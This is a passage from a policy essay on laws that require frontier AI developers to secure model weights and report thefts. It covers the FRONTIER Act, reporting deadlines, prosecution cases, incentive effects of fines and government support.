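The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, drops the injury requirement. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any copying or alteration of them, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If death or serious injury were imminent, the developer would also have to tell the police within 24 hours.

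This rule is much better for theft, although it may be slightly too broad. An engineer who opens the wrong folder has arguably had unauthorised access, so officials could receive many reports of harmless mistakes. The Commerce Department could reduce the burden by accepting very short reports in such cases.

The bill would also address vague frameworks by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for them. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were keeping their promises. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the promises were good enough. Auditors' access creates another way for secrets to leak, so the bill would let developers require auditors to read documents on site without copying them.

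Both state laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state rule, so a developer might eventually have to follow only the federal one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the separate state standards as in tension with the Trump administration's preference for federal legislation.

Confidential safety data gets less protection than weights. The three American definitions cover unauthorised access to weights but not to a list of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards, so a developer that lost such a list would usually have no duty under them to report it. The European code's term "serious cybersecurity breach" might be broad enough to cover the loss.

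### How reports help prosecutors

The length of a reporting deadline can determine whether police learn of a theft in time to make an arrest. Google went to the FBI eight days after it learned of Linwei Ding's presentation in Beijing, two days before he was due to fly there. A 72-hour deadline would have left police a week to stop him, whereas a 15-day deadline would have expired five days after his flight. None of these laws would have covered the documents he took, but an engineer with a copy of the weights could leave just as quickly.

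Most reports would go to a regulator that has no power to make arrests. California and New York allow their officials to pass reports to other agencies, but this takes time. A developer that wants an arrest should call the FBI on the day it discovers the theft, whatever reporting the law requires.

Reporting can also protect other companies from the same thief. In 2016 two hackers took records on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The hackers then broke into another company, Lynda.com. Uber was already under federal investigation over its data security when Sullivan hid the theft, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony. Hiding a theft can therefore be a crime even if no law specifically requires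 companies to report it, at least when a regulator is already investigating the company.

The best evidence on reporting duties comes from laws that require companies to tell consumers about stolen personal data. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. This modest effect came mainly from warning potential victims, and nobody can warn the potential victims of a stolen AI model as directly.

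The security duties can also help at trial, because a written framework, with records showing that staff followed it, is good evidence that the owner took reasonable measures to keep its secret. It would weaken a defence like Ding's that the company had been too open. But the records can also help the defence, especially if an auditor reported that engineers routinely ignored the rules on copying weights.

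### When a duty leads to fewer reports

The American reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or facts that point to one. A company that looks less carefully for thefts will therefore have fewer to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer notices 50% of thefts and voluntarily reports 40% of those, so the authorities learn of 20% of all thefts. If a legal duty raises the reporting rate to 90%, they learn of 45%. But if fear of liability also leads the developer to keep fewer logs, and it then notices only 20% of thefts, they learn of 18%, which is less than before the law.

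Regulators can require developers to monitor their systems for theft and have auditors check that they do. Legal protections can also make honest reporting less risky. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars courts from admitting a company's incident report as evidence, though litigants can still use the underlying facts. Congress could protect reports of stolen weights in the same way and still fine developers that hide a theft.

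The fine for hiding a theft has to be large enough to change a developer's decision. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million in business if a theft became known. A $1 million fine would not be enough to make it report, even if it were certain to be caught. Under the FRONTIER bill, hiding the theft for 200 days could cost $200 million, so a chance of being caught above one in four would be enough. In Europe, a company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, so the chance would only need to be above one in twelve.

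### Whether a developer can keep out a state

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights concluded that no developer could yet reliably stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND expected that reaching this level would take years and help from national security agencies. Gekker and colleagues agreed in 2026 that threats from states "exceed what any single company can address alone". The two assessments are not fully independent, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both. But at least one developer, Anthropic, has said much the same about itself. The security standard it adopted in 2025 for its most capable models expressly excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company from the threats it covered.

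Some of the necessary technology is unfinished. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues put two hardware projects among their ten top priorities. One would keep weights inside a secure part of the chip while the model runs, so that someone who controlled the rest of the computer could not read them. The other would build a tamper-resistant module to hold the weights.

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how much it would cost to secure weights against theft by states. Developers would have to pay for guarded buildings and special hardware, and research would slow because engineers would have to work without easy access to the weights. A law requiring this level of security today would put every frontier developer in violation. A lower standard is still worth having because it could stop most criminals and dishonest employees, and a foreign agency would need more skilled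 people and rarer hacking tools to get in.

### Help from the government

Private companies cannot provide some protections themselves. An intelligence agency with access to a foreign ministry's communications may learn that the ministry plans to steal a model. A developer cannot lawfully collect that information itself, and the agency can warn the developer only if someone at the company is cleared to receive the warning. An early warning like this helped GE protect its files from Xu Yanjun. Gekker and colleagues want the government to share classified intelligence with AI developers. Their experts ranked sharing threat information and incident reports second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

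The government can also vet personnel. A developer can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it cannot search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign service. Wide vetting would do serious harm, however, because AI companies employ many foreign engineers. Excluding people because of their nationality would turn away far more honest applicants than spies and could break American discrimination law. Vetting only the few people who can copy a complete set of weights would avoid most of this harm.

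### The objection that these duties punish the victim

A developer whose model weights are stolen by a foreign government is the victim of a crime. It may seem unfair for the developer's own government to threaten it with a fine for not reporting the theft within three days, since a homeowner has no duty to report a burglary.

However, the people a stolen model might hurt had no say in how the developer protected it. Federal law already requires anyone who discovers that explosives are missing from their stock to report it within 24 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. The American AI laws also do not fine a developer merely for being robbed, but only for hiding a reportable theft, breaking its own promises or violating some other duty.

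The objection has more force in Europe, where a regulator could decide after a theft that the developer's security had been inadequate. Almost any defence looks inadequate once someone has broken through it, so the regulator should judge the measures by what the developer knew beforehand. Governments may lack the expertise to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues found that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise and investment needed to govern AI agents, and assessing a developer's defences against a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be easier.

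The harm to other people also affects who should pay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a security measure costs $2 billion and reduces the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $30 billion, the measure is worth $500 million to the developer and $3 billion to everyone else. The developer would not buy it voluntarily, even though its total benefit of $3.5 billion exceeds its cost. A law could force the developer to pay the full price, but most of the benefit goes to the public, so it would be fairer for the government to share the cost. Gekker and colleagues similarly propose public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially.
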